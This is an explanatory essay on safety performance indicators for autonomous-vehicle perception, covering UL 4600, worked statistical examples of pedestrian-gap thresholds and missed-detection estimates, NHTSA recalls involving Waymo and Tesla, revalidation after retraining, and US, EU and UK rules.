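### A metric, a threshold and a claim

UL 4600, a standard Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, links the safety case to what happens on the road. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), the 281-page standard concerns the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe technology or tests. One chapter covers safety performance indicators (SPIs), defined broadly as safety-related performance metrics.

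*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the safety case. Smooth cornering is an SPI only if the safety case depends on it. Similarly, a miss rate of 1 per cent for one camera is an SPI only when the safety case states how many misses from that camera the car can tolerate after combining all its sensors.

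Safety performance indicators can apply at every level of the argument. Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into claims that it detects them, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot. Collisions are a lagging indicator for the top claim because they show a problem only after someone may have been hurt. Missed detections can reveal a problem earlier, which makes them a leading indicator.

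Unlike a runtime monitor, an SPI may be breached without the car needing to act. Koopman and Kane point out that some breaches can be found only by reviewing past data from the whole fleet.

### One metre from a pedestrian

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim is that the car stays at least one metre away from them. The figures below are invented to show how an SPI for that claim could work.

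Each time the car passes within three metres of a pedestrian, it logs the smallest gap, its speed, the location, the software version and a few seconds of sensor data. It also has to log passes that kept the required distance, because a count of breaches means little without the total number of passes.

The threshold cannot be zero, because a pedestrian may step towards a car that is driving correctly. Suppose the safety case allows one contact in a billion passes, and simulation suggests that at most 1 breach in 100,000 ends in contact. Breaches may then occur in at most

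$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-5}} = 10^{-4}$$

or 1 pass in 10,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making 1,000 passes a day, would need almost three years to reach a billion passes, but it would produce thousands of breaches a month at this rate. The table shows what one month of data can reveal.

| | One car | Fleet of 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in 30 days | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Breaches expected at the threshold | 3 | 3,000 |
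| Count that warrants investigation | 12 or more | 3,200 or more |
| Increase over the expected count | Fourfold | 7 per cent |
| What to suspect first | A dirty or faulty sensor | The shared software or the safety case |

If breaches are independent, chance alone would produce either of these counts less than once in 5,000 months. A limit of ten for individual cars would be too low, because about one healthy car in the fleet would reach it every month. But breaches are often not independent. Fifty outside a stadium on one evening are closer to a single event. A car that works in crowded streets should also be compared with others on the same streets.

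For rare incidents, only the fleet's record is useful. Koopman and Kane consider a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. One incident does not exceed that budget, even if it happens early. If the true rate is exactly one per 100 million kilometres, a fleet that drives that distance has a 26 per cent chance of two or more incidents and a 2 per cent chance of four or more. The developer should still investigate the first incident, since its cause may be missing from the safety case.

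### Pedestrians who never reach the log

The logged gap is the distance to where the world model placed the pedestrian. If perception places her half a metre too far away, the car logs a real gap of 0.7 metres as 1.2 metres. If perception never detects her, the car logs no pass. A car whose detector misses more pedestrians could therefore record fewer breaches.

One remedy is to analyse the recordings again later with a larger model, which doesn't have to run in real time and can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If it detects a pedestrian clearly at 10 metres, it can trace her back through earlier frames and count those in which the car should have detected her. The developer needs a random sample of recordings as well as those triggered by an alarm, because otherwise the cars will discard most of the encounters in which perception missed someone without raising an alarm. If a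 fleet has a million pedestrian encounters a day and a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, it misses ten people a day, and a random 1 per cent of its recordings will include one of them about every ten days.

The larger model can miss people too. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed, and it works here if the two models' misses are independent. If a is the number of pedestrians that only the car's software found, b the number that only the larger model found, and m the number that both found, the estimated number that neither found is

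$$\frac{ab}{m}$$

With a = 50, b = 150 and m = 9,800, the estimate is less than one person. If both models miss people in deep shadow, the true number could be much higher, and no one could tell from the recordings alone.

Data from other vehicles can reveal objects that one car missed, because a second car may have a clear view of them. This works better for a chain across a driveway, which is still there an hour later, than for a pedestrian. Contact reports can reveal objects that no sensor detected. The developer can look for unexplained jolts in the car's motion data, check returning cars for damage, and collect complaints from passengers, police and residents. These reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and the car may misinterpret the contact, as Cruise's taxi did in San Francisco.

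### A utility pole, gates and chains

Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, give some public evidence of how companies find and fix such errors. A software update counts as a recall if it corrects a safety defect. Manufacturers write the filings themselves, and Waymo left the cause field blank in the pole, gate and construction-zone cases below.

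On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system could give such poles a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting them would do. The world model included the pole but had this attribute wrong. A collision could happen only if the map also showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, the planned path ran through it, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

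Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all 672 affected cars had both updates by 6 June. Waymo described the software update as fully validated but gave no test results in the filing. One collision is too few to establish a rate, so a few months without another collision would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

The case of gates and chains took longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions with such barriers since December 2022. Waymo later told the regulator about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the collisions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without separating the two. The company says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began.

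Waymo released the final update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. It says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions but gives no figures. The last collision happened during the rollout, and the filing does not identify the version that car was running.

The dates allow a rough check of whether the rollout reduced collisions. Sixteen collisions in about two years averages two every three months. Waymo filed the recall about four and a half months after completing the rollout, and at the old rate there would have been about three collisions in that time. If the rate had not improved, the chance of having none would have been about 5 per cent. The filing lists none from that period, but it does not state that the list is complete up to May 2025.

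### Closed freeways and a hidden police officer

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible reasons for the May events. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception error. Waymo's recall over flooded roads the same month concerned how the cars responded to a hazard they had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

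Waymo restricted freeway driving after the events in each region. From 16 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down helps even when the software is unsure what it has detected. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo's June update did not keep its cars out of active construction zones. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways that month, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.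 The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, some of which may have had different causes from those in the spring.

Waymo filed another recall the same day over a different kind of error. On 8 May a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Based on AutoSpies' description, the car seems to have discarded the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. A world model that continued to represent people hidden from view, as Jha and colleagues propose, could have preserved the instruction. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, six months after the collision, but neither news account reports evidence of how well it works.

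### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. It perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, and it has since identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also describes further crashes, reported in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is a plausible common-cause failure, because the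 detector and the monitor both depended on the cameras and the same glare could make both fail.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA wrote its summary in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low.

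NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) says it covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July NHTSA asked for an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek. If the document compares performance with and without radar, it could show how much protection a second kind of sensor would have given.

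### What to redo when a network changes

A software update can introduce faults as well as fix them. Waymo's 2025 recall over stopped school buses covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The starting date suggests that the August release introduced the fault, which could have been in perception or planning. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one car passing in front of a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

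A better average score can hide such a change. Suppose an old detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test set and a retrained one misses 80. If the retrained detector finds 50 of the pedestrians the old one missed, it must also miss 30 that the old one found. The developer needs to examine those 30 misses, because they may share a cause that the developer ruled out in the old safety case.

Under the ISCaP template, the developer only has to remeasure the frame-level error rates. Salay and colleagues expect the frequency of hazardous situations to stay the same, unless the car's route or driving style is adapted to a particular detector's weaknesses, for instance by avoiding busy roads.

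Other parts of the evidence need more care. For example, ISCaP's formula for stopped cars assumes that misses are independent, but a new network may have longer runs of misses even if its average miss rate is lower. The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of evidence in a perception safety case.

| Part of the argument | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and limits on dangerous errors | Keep, if the rest of the car and its operating conditions are unchanged |
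| Test data | Keep, if still representative and not used to train or choose the new version |
| Error rates on single frames | Measure again |
| How long errors last | Measure again |
| Proof based on a perception contract | Keep, but test again whether the network meets the contract |
| Runtime monitor trained on the old network's errors | Retrain if necessary, and test again |
| Driving record | Count separately, and justify any credit for earlier versions |
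| SPI thresholds | Keep, but record results for each version |

The condition on test data is easy to break. A developer who tries 50 retrained versions and releases the one with the best test score has used the test set to choose the network, so the score is probably too favourable. A fresh test set avoids this, but collecting rare cases again is expensive.

Results from simulations that inject errors into the perception output can remain valid after the perception network is retrained, because they show how the rest of the car responds to those errors. Nascimento and colleagues designed their method to be independent of the sensors and networks that produce the errors. The results apply only to the kinds of error that the researchers injected, so the developer has to check whether the new network makes any others.

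### What the rules require

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) and feed the results back into the safety case, but US federal law does not require them to follow the standard. Manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order also requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Neither rule requires companies to report routinely how often their perception systems miss pedestrians.

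European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the manufacturer to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and to report safety-critical events in service. The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 combines a safety case with monitoring and reporting in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company responsible for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves. It also requires the government to monitor the general performance of such vehicles and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Secondary regulations set the detailed duties.

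These rules mostly cover events and whole-vehicle behaviour, so they address perception only indirectly. A rule that required reports only of crashes would not have covered the passes of stopped school buses addressed by Waymo's 2025 recall, because none of them caused a collision. For earlier warning, a regulator could ask for a few SPIs for each software version, such as the rate of late pedestrian detections in a random sample of recordings, along with the number of encounters and the method used to find the misses.
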